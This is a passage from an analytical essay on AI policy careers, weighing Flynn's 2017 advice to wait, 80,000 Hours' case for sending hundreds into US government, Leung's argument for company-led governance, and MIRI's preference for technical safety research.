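Some of these recommendations are much easier for an official to act on than others. Someone who runs a grant programme can fund safety research right away, but committing to the common good is a declaration, and avoiding arms races is a goal without a method. In comments that Flynn quoted, Brundage said roughly that there were many imaginable ways to avoid a race and nobody really knew which was best. He also worried that the joint projects might create new opportunities for information to leak and make AI a more political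 issue than it needed to be. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers, with money or hardware, in return for inspections, though he thought this had drawbacks too.

### What reviewers and readers disputed

Twelve people commented on drafts of the essay, including Brundage, Dafoe and Leung. Flynn had the impression that all of them accepted disentanglement as a fair description of a type of research. Some doubted that it was as important, or as central to AI strategy, as he claimed. As he understood it, they disagreed about how many well-defined questions were still available, and how much the answers would help in making good recommendations. The objection is serious because, if plenty of such questions were available, an ordinary lawyer or political scientist could have done useful work in 2017, and there was much less reason to send most recruits elsewhere to wait.

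Leung noticed that his scheme left out a middle step. Before an official can implement a strategy, somebody has to compare the legal and political mechanisms that could carry it out. *AI Policy Levers*, which she and her colleagues published in 2021, is an example of this work.

The best objection in the comments came from a reader with experience of the medical establishment, who wrote that ten smart effective altruists asked to theorise about it would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. Governments and AI companies are complex organisations too, so strategists might need experience of working in them more than they need conceptual clarity. On this view, people should still take government jobs, but as part of the research rather than only after it. Brundage's guide is closer to this reader's view than to Flynn's. He wrote that much of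 what a policy person needs to know, such as which levers to pull and who the key people are, isn't in books and has to be learned by working in or around governments and companies.

The forum user klevanoff, in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, objected to waiting. Klevanoff claimed an inside view of the policy world and reported that Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had certainly noticed Putin's remark about AI that month. China had a national AI strategy, and American think tanks were hiring. Klevanoff argued that if careful people held back, others would write the policies with less thought and gain the reputation and contacts that came from doing so. People who spoke up early could introduce officials to AI as a safety problem before someone else introduced it as a military one.

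klevanoff also wanted strategists to make small, reversible mistakes early and learn from them, but conceded that they might not know which mistakes were reversible. That concession gives away a good deal, since Flynn's case for waiting depended on how hard it is to undo a policy. The point about other people filling the gap is harder to answer. Flynn compared acting now with acting later on better information, and left out what everyone else would do in the meantime.

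Another commenter asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested that it might be better to start somewhere and correct course, since some policy areas might stay open to influence for only one to five years. The user WillPearson observed that politicians were preparing for narrow AI, which does one job well, because they expected it to put people out of work. WillPearson suggested that people who cared about the long term could first build a reputation on that issue, as long as they made it clear that this was the start of a longer effort.

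### Influence before a purpose

Flynn was asking people to gain influence before they knew what they would use it for. There is a sensible case for this, because senior posts take years to reach and people have to start early, just as doctors train before an epidemic begins. But unlike medical students, Flynn's recruits didn't know even roughly what they would have to do when the time came.

An official's influence also tends to be limited to one part of government, so someone who can change export rules can't do much about liability law. Wiblin suggested to Brundage that someone's career might go well and still leave them on a congressional committee that turned out not to matter. Brundage replied that they should be opportunistic and leave a committee that was losing relevance, and that no single job would lock them in forever. That works for a young staffer but less well for a senior official,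 whose influence comes largely from years spent in one agency. Putting people in many agencies would help, because some would end up in the right place by luck, but it would take far more people than the field had.

Waiting is also hardest for the recruits who succeed. A congressional aide whose boss has to vote on an AI bill next week can't keep answering that the strategic picture is still unclear, or the boss will stop asking. The most successful recruits would have been the first who had to make policy, with little more to guide them than Flynn's short list.

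Flynn set no test for when the picture was clear enough to stop waiting, and gave nobody the job of deciding. For direction, he looked to the effective altruism community, which he hoped would become a "strong self-reinforcing career network" for policy people. That would leave many officials depending on a few strategists to be right. One commenter argued for less centralisation, saying that a recommendation deserves more trust when many people have reached it separately.

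The urgency in Brundage's guide is also hard to reconcile with a long wait. He wanted answers soon because solutions could take a long time to implement, and because some questions are easier to deal with while AI is less advanced and fewer interests are entrenched. Those are good reasons to do the research quickly, but also to start on policy before the research is finished.

Taking an influential job as preparation was probably still a decent bet for an individual graduate. Most people need some years of general experience anyway, and someone who took a government job in 2018 and was never needed for AI policy work would have lost little. The field as a whole was taking a bigger risk, because it had no second plan if the research didn't produce useful answers.

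The "No longer endorsed" label on Flynn's essay gives no date or reason. About three years after he posted the essay, a reader asked for an updated assessment and got no reply in the thread. The reader didn't mention the label, which is weak evidence that Flynn added it after that comment. He went on to a fellowship at CSET, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, so he is unlikely to have given up on policy careers altogether. He may have decided that the bottleneck had cleared, or that it had never been the main problem.

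Brundage did publish his reasons for a later move. In 2017 he had ranked advocacy below research because proposals were lacking. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he would work on both because he didn't expect AI to be as safe or useful as it could be unless people worked together to make it so.

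## The case for sending hundreds of people into US government work

Flynn told recruits in 2017 to try for influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, but he didn't say how many people the field needed there or how they should get in. Niel Bowerman, whom 80,000 Hours had hired as its specialist on AI policy careers, addressed both questions in an article the organisation published on 31 January 2019. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours invited US citizens to get in touch so that Bowerman could help them enter the field.

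According to its summary, the article drew on three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several academics and non-profit staff who had advised the government. It also drew on conversations with researchers at AI companies and universities and with experts at foundations. These are sensible people to ask about how Washington works, but they are a poor sample for judging how often a career there proves worthwhile, because someone who joined an agency, got nowhere and left after four years was unlikely to be among them.

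80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023, but the 2019 summary already contains the main claims, including "room for hundreds of people" in roles that might one day let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. Most of the supporting detail here, and all of the arithmetic, comes from the revised text, so readers in 2019 may have seen something different. The revision was slightly more cautious, changing "room for hundreds" to "potentially room for hundreds" and "a chance" of having little social impact to "a significant chance".

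### What had changed since 2017

The research bottleneck that Flynn described remained, and governments hadn't taken up the subject either. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted a passage of Bowerman's article, apparently from the 2019 version, which says of governments that "we have not seen evidence of much engagement on more speculative, long-term risks". The 2023 version omits that sentence and instead quotes President Biden on the need for new laws.

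There were more places to work, though. Helen Toner had just helped found CSET at Georgetown University. 80,000 Hours, introducing its podcast interview with her, said CSET would help policymakers prepare for technical changes that might threaten international peace. The federal government also had far more vacancies than the groups Flynn recruited for, even if most of its vacancies had nothing to do with AI.

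Bowerman and Flynn both feared that early decisions about AI could set a course that would be hard to change, but they also drew different lessons from this. Flynn concluded that people should hold back from proposing policies until they knew which ones were right. In the 2023 text, 80,000 Hours advises readers to look for the policy areas where such decisions are most likely and work there, because by the time such a trap is obvious, it is often too late to avoid it.

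The case for government work is stronger if officials can do good without a finished strategy. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things happening. More often, they thought they had helped by stopping a policy that would have done unintended harm. Spotting a bad plan takes less knowledge than designing a good one, so their experience partly answers Flynn. But an official who can't answer the questions on Flynn's list won't always recognise a harmful plan either, and the 2023 text limits the point to preventing "obviously bad things".

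Bowerman thanks Flynn, Dafoe, Toner and Garfinkel for their comments, so it would be wrong to see Bowerman and Flynn as opponents. Their pieces differed mostly in scale and in practical help. Readers of Flynn's essay learned that influence might be useful later, while Bowerman's article gave them a list of degrees, fellowships and committees.

### Four reasons to choose government

Bowerman began with the power of the US government and its likely interest in advanced AI. The military and economic motives for that interest are much the same as those Dafoe and Leung gave. The 2023 text adds that the Defense Department employs almost 3 million people and spends over $800 billion a year, but that the leading AI companies have far more technical expertise in AI than the armed forces do.

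He then argued that individuals can matter in an organisation this large. Most of the mid-level and senior employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could name a time when they had made a large difference, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars, saving hundreds of millions, or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and took them to show only that such people feel influential. A better argument is that politicians have to cover every subject, so they rely on specialists both to carry out their decisions and to tell them what their priorities should be.

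Bowerman's third reason was a shortage of people who understood AI. At every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours attended, speakers complained about the government's lack of AI expertise. Much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers, which is less encouraging for international relations graduates, but the government also seemed to want people who knew both policy and the technology.

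Finally, a government career was a good default even if AI policy came to nothing. An official could switch to working on pandemics or preventing war between great powers, or leave with experience that other employers respected.

The article also compares government with earning to give, which 80,000 Hours had demoted the year before. Everyone would like more money, so competition for high salaries is fierce, but far fewer people have a personal reason to want influence over a government budget. Someone with a given amount of talent should therefore be able to direct more dollars in government, even allowing for a donor's much greater freedom in spending money.

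None of this shows how the recruit would differ from whoever would otherwise have had the job. 80,000 Hours admits in the 2023 text that it doesn't know how far extra concern about AI's long-term effects leads to better decisions than a typical talented official would make. This is a large gap in the case, because even in a powerful office, the recruit adds nothing if the other candidate would have blocked the same bad plan.

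### The routes in

The revised article ranks seven ways to start, though 80,000 Hours calls the order highly uncertain. A job at a leading AI company comes first, followed by fellowships that include a government job, such as the Presidential Management Fellows programme for people with new advanced degrees and TechCongress for mid-career technologists. The others are a postgraduate course with research on AI policy, a Washington think tank, a job as a congressional staffer, a prestigious master's or law degree followed by a federal job, and contract work for one of the government's advanced research agencies. Contractors often become programme managers at those agencies, where they may oversee more than $10 million of research a year.

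It is firmer about what to avoid, and advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because people who start at the bottom of an agency find it very hard to rise. A law degree or a relevant master's lets them start higher up. Congressional offices are an exception because junior staffers there learn more, make better contacts, and can later try to join the staff of a committee, where most of the influence over legislation is.

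The recommended degrees are law at Yale, Harvard or possibly another top-six law school; public policy or security studies at a top-six policy school; and machine learning at a top-ten computer science department. The school matters because Washington is so large that people make snap judgements about one another based on credentials. One interviewee said that when government colleagues learn that someone went to Yale Law School, they sometimes joke awkwardly that this person will probably be their boss one day. 80,000 Hours had collected no data on whether such colleagues were right, but it had an older estimate that Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to get into Congress had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding.

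Officials also advised finding someone who was rising quickly, winning that person's trust and becoming indispensable to them, which they thought worked faster than almost any other tactic. The career paid poorly by corporate standards, meant weeks of up to 80 hours for the ambitious, and required a security clearance that recent drug use could put at risk.

The call for hundreds of people was aimed at a fairly small group. The 2019 summary already singled out Americans who had been to a top graduate school or could get into one. In 2017, Raemon had complained that only a few sorts of people could realistically help, and this applied nearly as well to the policy advice as to the technical research it was meant to complement.

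### How much money an official controls

To show that senior officials matter, the article divides the federal government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level. Discretionary spending is the part that Congress decides each year, as opposed to programmes such as Social Security that run under standing law. The text gives the total as $1.2 trillion, but the table beneath it shows $425 million for each of 4,000 political appointees, which comes to $1.7 trillion. According to a footnote, the budget had grown to $1.7 trillion by 2022, so apparently someone updated the table but not the text.

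Dividing $1.2 trillion by the same headcounts gives a fair idea of what the table looked like in 2019, provided the headcounts haven't changed.

| Group | People | Per person in the 2023 table | Per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
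| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The Senior Executive Service (SES) is the top layer of career officials, just below presidential appointees. The 2019 amounts are about 30% lower, but that doesn't really change the argument, because $300 million is still a lot of money for one person.

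The double counting is a bigger problem. Each of the four rows divides up the whole budget, so the amounts in the 2023 version add up to $6.8 trillion, four times the actual budget. The table credits a $10 million research grant, for example, once to the appointee who runs the department, again to the senior official who runs the division, and again to the employee who reads the applications, but they can't all decide where it goes. 80,000 Hours points this out and calls the figures an upper bound on the average. It guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones.

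The money is also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. By the article's numbers, the Defense Department gets nearly half of the discretionary budget, and much of any department's money goes to salaries, fuel and buildings, where no individual official could redirect it.

The table shows that government jobs can be big jobs, but even a perfect version would show little about which of them matter for AI. Budgets are a poor measure of power over AI companies. A large budget helps an official who wants to pay for safety research, but it doesn't help much with a company as rich as Google. Most of the ways a government can restrain such a company are rules, licences and court cases, which cost the government very little. The official who drafts an export rule for chips may control almost no money. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this. It says that an official's influence is probably not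 best thought of in terms of budgets, and gives the example of negotiating an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom.

### The odds of reaching a senior post

The article then estimates the chance of promotion to the SES. It uses what it calls a very simplistic model, in which only federal employees in Washington move up to the SES, and calculates that an entrant can expect to spend 6% of their career in the SES. It concludes that the average reader's chance of getting into the SES at some point is higher than 6%, because nobody spends a whole career at that level.

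The 6% doesn't follow from the article's other figures. If the workforce stays the same size and careers are equally long, the average share of a career spent in the SES equals the share of employees who are in it at any moment. The article gives about 7,000 SES positions and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, or 1.9%. Including political appointees brings the total to 12,000 positions, or 3.2%. For 7,000 positions to be 6%, the Washington workforce would have to be about 117,000.

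The article doesn't give the missing step. An earlier version may have counted only employees with degrees, or only those in professional grades, which would shrink the workforce to roughly the right size. Or the 6% may have started as the chance of ever reaching the SES. If people who reach it stay for ten years of a thirty-year career, then 5.7% of entrants must reach it for 1.9% of all working years to fall in the SES. If so, the article makes the same correction twice when it goes on to say that the chance must be higher than 6%.

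To set its recruiting target, the article uses a rounder figure of about 10% for a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role. It calls for at least 20 senior people who understand advanced AI, on the assumption that at least that many senior offices will have a part in the decisions. With a 10% chance each, producing 20 would take about 200 entrants. The 10% is a guess, but a reasonable one. If the average employee's chance is around 6%, someone with a Yale law degree and a good mentor could well have a 10% chance or better.

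The multiplication is less reliable than the 10%. It counts people who reach a senior post at any time in their lives, but they need to be in that post when a decision about AI comes up. If those who reach senior posts spend ten years of a thirty-year career in them, and entrants are of all ages, 200 people would fill about seven senior posts at any one time. Filling 20 would take about 600 people. If all 200 joined within a few years of each other, more of them would be senior at the same time, but people who joined in 2019 and spent their last ten years in senior posts would hold them from about 2039 to 2049.

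The 20 also have to end up in offices that deal with AI. According to a footnote in the article, very few of the 4,000 political appointments have anything to do with it. Recruits would aim for those, but not all of them would succeed. If one in four of those who became senior worked in a relevant office, the field would need 800 entrants to put 20 people there, even without accounting for when they arrived.

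These corrections all raise the number, so "hundreds" still holds and 200 looks like the low end. It would be hard to find 200 people to work in or near the US government, because in January 2023 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had only about half that many people outside technical research worldwide. 80,000 Hours accepted that each new entrant would matter less as the numbers grew, but thought the field was far from the point where it should stop recruiting.

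### Why the median entrant would achieve little

After arguing for the career, 80,000 Hours says in the 2023 text that the median outcome is little social impact. To have much impact, an official would have to be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to choose the right action. AI would also have to bring serious dangers or benefits, and some decisions would have to fix its course for a long time. Getting countries and companies to cooperate would have to be possible, but not so easy that others would achieve it anyway.

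If each of these five conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the article gives no probabilities and the conditions are surely connected, but it shows how a career can be a good bet even though it will probably disappoint. The recommendation depends on the rare successes being very large. 80,000 Hours warned off people who would find it demoralising to work for decades with a low chance of success.

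The condition about cooperation gets the most historical support. After three decades of climate talks, only a handful of countries had legally binding targets and global carbon emissions were still rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, sharply cut the gases that damage the ozone layer, but those gases mattered much less to the world economy than carbon does. Cooperation might be easier on AI than on climate if only a few parties can afford to build the most advanced systems, since fewer would have to agree, but it might also be harder because whoever is ahead has so much to gain from staying there.

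Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a moment when a decision fixes a course that is hard to change later. Garfinkel gave the article several examples of how AI could produce one. Tension over AI might help start a war that does irreversible harm. There might be one brief chance to set up a better-coordinated international order. AI might make one of several possible political systems permanent, most worryingly a totalitarian one. One country or company might win the race and get a disproportionate say in later choices, such as how people use other powerful technologies.

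Critical junctures may never come. AI could develop gradually, with no moment mattering much more than the others, or its effects could fade. The industrial revolution gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that must have looked permanent, but after a couple of centuries it is eroding. The article also makes the more worrying point that a clever, well-meaning person alive during the industrial revolution would probably have had no idea how to make it go better in the long run, and being present at a juncture is little use without that knowledge.

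80,000 Hours thought critical junctures were most plausible if AI that outperforms people at most valuable work arrived suddenly or unexpectedly, and suggested that readers might concentrate on that case. This conflicts with the rest of the argument, because a sudden arrival leaves governments the least time to act. If AI advances gradually, officials have years to hold hearings and write rules, but each decision probably matters less and others can correct it. Policy careers look most valuable if change is fast enough to make a few decisions crucial but slow enough for the government to make them. That seems perfectly possible, but it is a narrower basis for the argument than the claim that the US government is powerful.

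### Long careers and short administrations

Bowerman knew that the slowness of government was a weakness. Some of the people he consulted expected ambitious entrants to rise much faster than usual, while others said promotion takes longer in government than elsewhere because it depends less on merit.

A student who read the article in 2019, spent three years on a law degree and then needed another twelve to fifteen years to reach the SES would get there between 2034 and 2037. By the forecasts in use at the time, this was early enough. Even the 2023 text cites a median expert estimate of 122 years until machines can do every human job. But if the important decisions come around 2030, the student will have eight years' experience and a mid-level job.

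80,000 Hours offered two answers. People could bypass many of the lower government ranks by building a reputation at a university or think tank and then taking a political appointment, although competition for those posts is extreme. They could also become experts whom officials consult regardless of which office makes the decision. The second answer is better because it works at a much lower rank and doesn't require anyone to predict which agency will end up in charge of AI. It also weakens the argument based on headcount, because if a well-informed 30-year-old adviser can do the job, the number of recruits who reach the Senior Executive Service is the wrong measure.

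Changes of administration are another problem, because 80,000 Hours expected the most influence over AI policy to lie with political appointees, who leave when the presidency changes hands. Serving one party's president can also hurt a person's chances with the other party. If the parties hold the White House for equal periods, a recruit with a known allegiance can get an appointment only about half the time. The risk is worse for the group than for any one member, because if most of the 200 recruits favoured the same party, they would be shut out at the same time. The field might have many appointees under one president and almost none under the next, and the crucial decision might come under either. Recruiting from both parties would keep the number of appointees steadier.

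The article replies that people should think carefully before declaring allegiance to a party, and that civil servants can stay neutral until they have a chance at one of the most senior posts. This is sound advice for agency employees, but it doesn't help congressional staffers, who almost always have to choose a party at the start. Congressional work was one of the routes that 80,000 Hours particularly recommended.

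### The November 2025 guide

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published a new guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, and the old article now refers readers to it for current advice. The guide still treats the US government as possibly the single most important actor in how AI develops. It mainly covers where in that government to work.

The guide assesses influence differently, separating formal powers, such as the right to fund research or regulate companies, from informal ones, such as setting an agenda or persuading people who have formal powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts because it controls exports of advanced chips. The White House counts despite its offices' very small staffs and budgets, because around 2,000 people there help direct an executive branch of about three million. The test is whether a workplace controls money or relevant rules, or can reliably influence those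 who do. It is a better test than dollars per official and would have ranked some offices very differently.

The guide also emphasizes "policy windows", short periods when a subject has wide attention and change becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. A policy window is a more modest idea than a critical juncture because it requires only that politicians are ready to act, whether or not what they do lasts. Windows are also much easier to find in history, so an official can prepare for one without believing that the whole future of AI depends on it. The guide's model is the biosecurity specialists who very quickly became trusted advisers when COVID-19 arrived, because they already had the knowledge and the contacts.

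This partly repeats Flynn's 2017 advice, but without the wait for researchers to supply a direction. 80,000 Hours now tells readers to start with the danger that worries them most and work back to a policy. Someone afraid of AI systems taking control might press for safety evaluations before release, and someone afraid of catastrophic misuse might work on liability rules. A later 80,000 Hours career review, *AI policy in the US government*, goes further and says that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, which is roughly the reverse of Flynn's position. But like Flynn, it warns of mistakes, and it rates government work as more likely to do accidental harm than most other careers in AI governance, partly because bad policy is hard to reverse.

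The old warning about the median entrant also moved from the body of an article to a headline. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (February 2026), a newsletter summary of the guide, tells readers to stay flexible rather than work towards a single narrow goal.

The guide still favours general experience early on, even an internship in Congress spent largely answering phones. Its biggest practical change is to advise readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to move to AI work sooner. It suggests that they choose short or part-time master's courses over long law degrees and doctorates, apply for fellowships that quickly place them where policy is made, and consider congressional jobs that need only a bachelor's degree. Three to five years from the guide's publication is late 2028 to late 2030. A reader who instead followed the 2023 recommendation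 and started a three-year law degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2029, after that period had begun.

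## The case for AI companies or technical research instead

Some people who shared Bowerman's worry about AI didn't think Washington was the best place to work on it. One group thought the companies building AI would have to write the first rules, because nobody else understood the technology well enough. Another, centred on MIRI, thought the main thing missing was knowledge of how to build a safe system, and that officials couldn't supply it.

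### Leung's case for the companies

In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung argued that companies should lead on AI governance. A year later she finished a thesis predicting that the state would take more control of AI. The two positions are compatible because the thesis is about what states would do, while the talk is about who ought to lead while the rules are still forming. In the published transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), she defined governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer a group of actors towards solving a shared problem across borders. This definition includes setting technical benchmarks and checking that companies keep their promises, so a company can govern without being able to pass laws.

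Her first claim was that states are badly equipped to lead at this early stage. She accepted the usual reasons for looking to them: they have political authority, only they can legislate, and they have a duty to provide public goods. But AI crosses borders, beyond which a state has little authority. Laws are also written for a technology as it is at the time, so they go out of date quickly. Officials who can't judge where AI is heading will tend either to clamp down out of fear or to do too little too late.

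Leung's second claim was that AI companies don't have these handicaps. They employ the experts, see new results before anyone else, and can adjust their rules as the technology changes. Large ones already work across many jurisdictions because their customers, staff and suppliers are all over the world.

She expected the most resistance to her third claim, that companies can have good commercial reasons to lead in the public interest. A company that stays out of the discussion may end up with expensive regulation, as American biotechnology firms did when the government banned some products and restricted exports of others. The cheapest way to avoid this is to do most of what a regulator would want before being asked. Angering customers and employees also costs money, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all just faced protests over uses of their AI. A company also can't make a profit if advanced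 AI wrecks the markets and political systems it depends on.

Leung also gave examples of companies already governing. Firms that make DNA to order began screening orders for signs of malicious use, and a couple of years later this became US policy. IBM and the security firm RSA did much of the early work to get strong encryption into commercial products, and their methods largely became American standards. She didn't think companies were enough by themselves, because they can't legislate and outside groups are often better at monitoring them. She wanted companies to go first, in a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

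Moving early to avoid expensive regulation only makes sense if a company expects governments to regulate, so the third claim depends partly on the state power that the first claim plays down. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had earlier told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation", which suggests he was not hurrying to get ahead of it.

After the talk, someone asked Leung why Google had backed away from selling AI to the government when Microsoft hadn't. Leung replied that some companies might care a lot about safety and ethics, and others "really just don't. And they can get away with it". Voluntary rules are weakest in this situation, because someone who wants to order a dangerous DNA sequence only needs to find one firm that doesn't screen, and one careless AI company near the front of the field puts pressure on all the others.

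### What readers and a colleague replied

A reader who commented under the transcript thought Leung had attacked a straw man by treating regulation as a list of prohibitions that legislators fix in advance. A government can also set broad principles and leave experts to write the detailed rules, let companies do what they like if they show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible for the results. The reader gave Britain's fertility and nuclear regulators as good examples, and was happy for industry to take a lead as long as governments could play a similarly important role.

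This is a good answer to the complaint that law is slow, because legislators don't have to rewrite a requirement to "show us that it is safe" whenever the technology changes. It does less about the lack of expertise, because someone at the regulator still has to judge the company's evidence. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of engineering, but in 2018 there was no agreed way to show that an advanced AI system was safe. If anything, that was a reason to get more people who understood AI into government, as Bowerman wanted.

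Two or three years after the talk, another reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it. One of Leung's colleagues there replied with quick personal views and warned that others might disagree. By then the European Commission had proposed comprehensive AI legislation, the press and politicians were paying far more attention, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy looked like. All this counted against the first two claims, since governments were going to act anyway and it made sense to try to steer them.

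The colleague also doubted that AI governance was a single thing that anyone could lead. The colleague thought companies were probably best placed to develop standards that might later inform legislation, but that nobody should expect them to work out how the US should update its antitrust law. On the third claim, the colleague thought companies had reasons to behave well, and that outsiders could strengthen those reasons, but wasn't sure they outweighed the reasons to behave badly. Leung, who later worked on AI for the British government, doesn't appear in the exchange.

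### Company jobs and government jobs

80,000 Hours partly agreed with Leung about where people should work. In the 2023 version of Bowerman's article, 80,000 Hours generally recommends a policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. Anthropic didn't exist in 2019, so at least the list of companies is newer than the original article. There are five reasons:

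- In the immediate term, the leading companies probably matter more to the development of AI than the US government does.
- They have fewer senior people, so each one is likely to have more influence.
- It should be fairly easy to move from a company into government later.
- People in companies are less likely to need to work on unimportant subjects in order to get promoted.
- They learn more about AI than they would almost anywhere else.

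The last three reasons are about preparing for later jobs, and they fit with the view that government will matter most in the end. 80,000 Hours adds that the reasons count only against working in government now, not against moving there later if it takes a more active part in AI. It also judges that work inside key governments is more neglected than work inside the top companies, which is a reason to choose government. The list leaves out a conflict of interest. A company's policy staff work for an employer that wants to release products, and a small senior team isn't much use if it can't say no to that employer.

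On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2019, Wiblin put the choice to Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and to Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two researchers on Clark's team who had moved there from FHI. Clark said that, "somewhat self-destructively", he would mostly encourage people to go into the US government. He thought that OpenAI already had reasonable agreement on the big, hard decisions, while the government had little knowledge and no settled opinions, and that hundreds more people there would have a dramatic effect.

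Wiblin was surprised, but Bowerman agreed that long-term thinking was scarcer in government. Clark was arguing against his own recruiting interests, which makes his advice more credible than a company's usual pitch, but he still had some interest in giving it. He also said that every AI research organisation wanted officials it could talk to without so much translation, and such officials are useful to a company whether or not they restrain it.

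Brundage was more guarded, telling the 80,000 Hours audience that government work could have very high expected value but "could also be a disaster and a huge waste of time". He recommended OpenAI, which he described as large enough for the rest of the field to notice what it did but small enough for one person to influence.

### What the OpenAI staff wanted from government

Askell thought people were too quick to apply the idea of an arms race between countries to companies. Companies often race to develop products, such as aircraft, without abandoning safety, she argued. Small changes to what each side stands to gain or lose can make a race much more cooperative, particularly if everyone shares the benefits of success and the damage from an unsafe system. She described two sorts of remedy on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One is to build trust, so that each developer expects the others to be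 careful. The other is to change the incentives, for instance with a regulation that bars developers from releasing a system until they have shown it is safe.

Only a government can impose that regulation. Aircraft makers also need a government's approval before airlines can fly a new model, so Askell's example is better evidence for competition under regulation than for companies managing by themselves.

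Clark's account is hard to reconcile with Leung's third claim. He told 80,000 Hours that technology companies said publicly that everything was fine, but privately told regulators that they needed legislation on facial recognition. They explained that they were selling it for uses that made their own employees uncomfortable and found it difficult to restrain themselves. If he was right, some companies didn't trust their own incentives. Clark also said that corporate researchers could break their employers' communications rules by talking openly about the downsides of AI.

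OpenAI was trying out company-led governance that same day. It had just announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the large one. This was roughly what Leung had recommended, since the company saw a possible danger before any legislator could and acted on it. Some AI researchers complained that they couldn't reproduce the results, and others disliked the alarming headlines. Brundage said OpenAI wanted to set a norm for other AI companies, but he also told 80,000 Hours that the decision might have been different if someone else had been about to release a model a hundred times bigger.

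### Technical research first

In 2016, the White House science office asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI replied that technical research was the "best available tool" for dealing with concerns about advanced systems and for learning what else needed doing. It proposed three kinds of work: giving systems goals that match what their operators intend, making them pursue those goals reliably, and making them safe to correct or shut down when their designers have made a mistake. MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could do so much good in the near term.

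MIRI was open to government involvement, mostly as a supporter of research. It worried that developers in a race would neglect safety, and it suggested incentives for them to work together, perhaps across companies and countries. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report the White House published that autumn "very promising" because it recommended investing in research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them.

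There is a strong argument for doing technical research before policy. A law can require a company to show that its system is safe, but only if somebody knows what evidence would show that. Until then, an official with the power to block a launch has no good way of deciding when to allow one. A technical solution would also be useful to whoever builds advanced AI first, including a company in a country with no safety law. The weakness is that companies may build advanced AI before the research is finished, in which case somebody has to get the researchers more time.

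By the early 2020s, people at MIRI were much gloomier about governments. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance at over 50% that any given government, such as the American or British, would prepare for advanced AI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. He thought the first people to build such an AI would have to use it to stop anyone else from building one that destroyed the world. In a passage reproduced in *Practically a Book Review*, he wrote that nothing powerful enough to do this was "inside the Overton Window of politics", the range of ideas that politicians can safely support.

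### COVID as a test of government

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought the case for policy work had failed a test in the pandemic. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalled advising effective altruists in early 2021 to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. He suggested a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that "despite valiant effort" the effective altruists had achieved approximately nothing, though a ban ought to have been much easier to achieve than restraints on AI. Governments often fund gain-of-function research, few people have a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

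Soares considered two replies. He admitted he didn't really understand the first, that AI might need only small and fairly crude government action. He had more sympathy for the second, that governments listen to senior advisers and the effective altruists in pandemic policy were still junior. But he doubted that good advisers make much difference at any rank, and he asked why anyone expected reasonable people to have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

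Some people who replied to Soares had worked on policy and thought he had given up too early. One said that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform, and credited much of the recent law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices to a campaign that took eight years and $100 million. Another said Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness because the lobby for it had good enough contacts to get the money onto the agenda, but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. A commenter in Britain had concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence. Others asked what the valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns.

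Counterexamples included the response to the Y2K bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids and the programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares answered that AI was harder than any of these, so a plan that depended on governments would succeed only if they did better than they ever had.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than Soares suggested. He judged the results less than two years after giving his advice, when the work had hardly started by the activists' timetable. The pandemic showed that a small group of newcomers couldn't change biosecurity policy much in that time. That should worry anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years, but it is weak evidence of what the same people could do after fifteen years in government.

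### Slowing AI down, and MIRI's change of direction

In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked why so few people who feared the technology had considered restraint. The question was fair to both sides, since Dafoe had called stopping AI politically infeasible in 2017 and MIRI had advised against broad regulation the year before. The belief that AI can't be slowed down remains largely untested if nobody seriously tries. By July 2023, 80,000 Hours listed slowing development among the possible aims of AI policy, for cases where new systems might advance faster than people's ability to control them.

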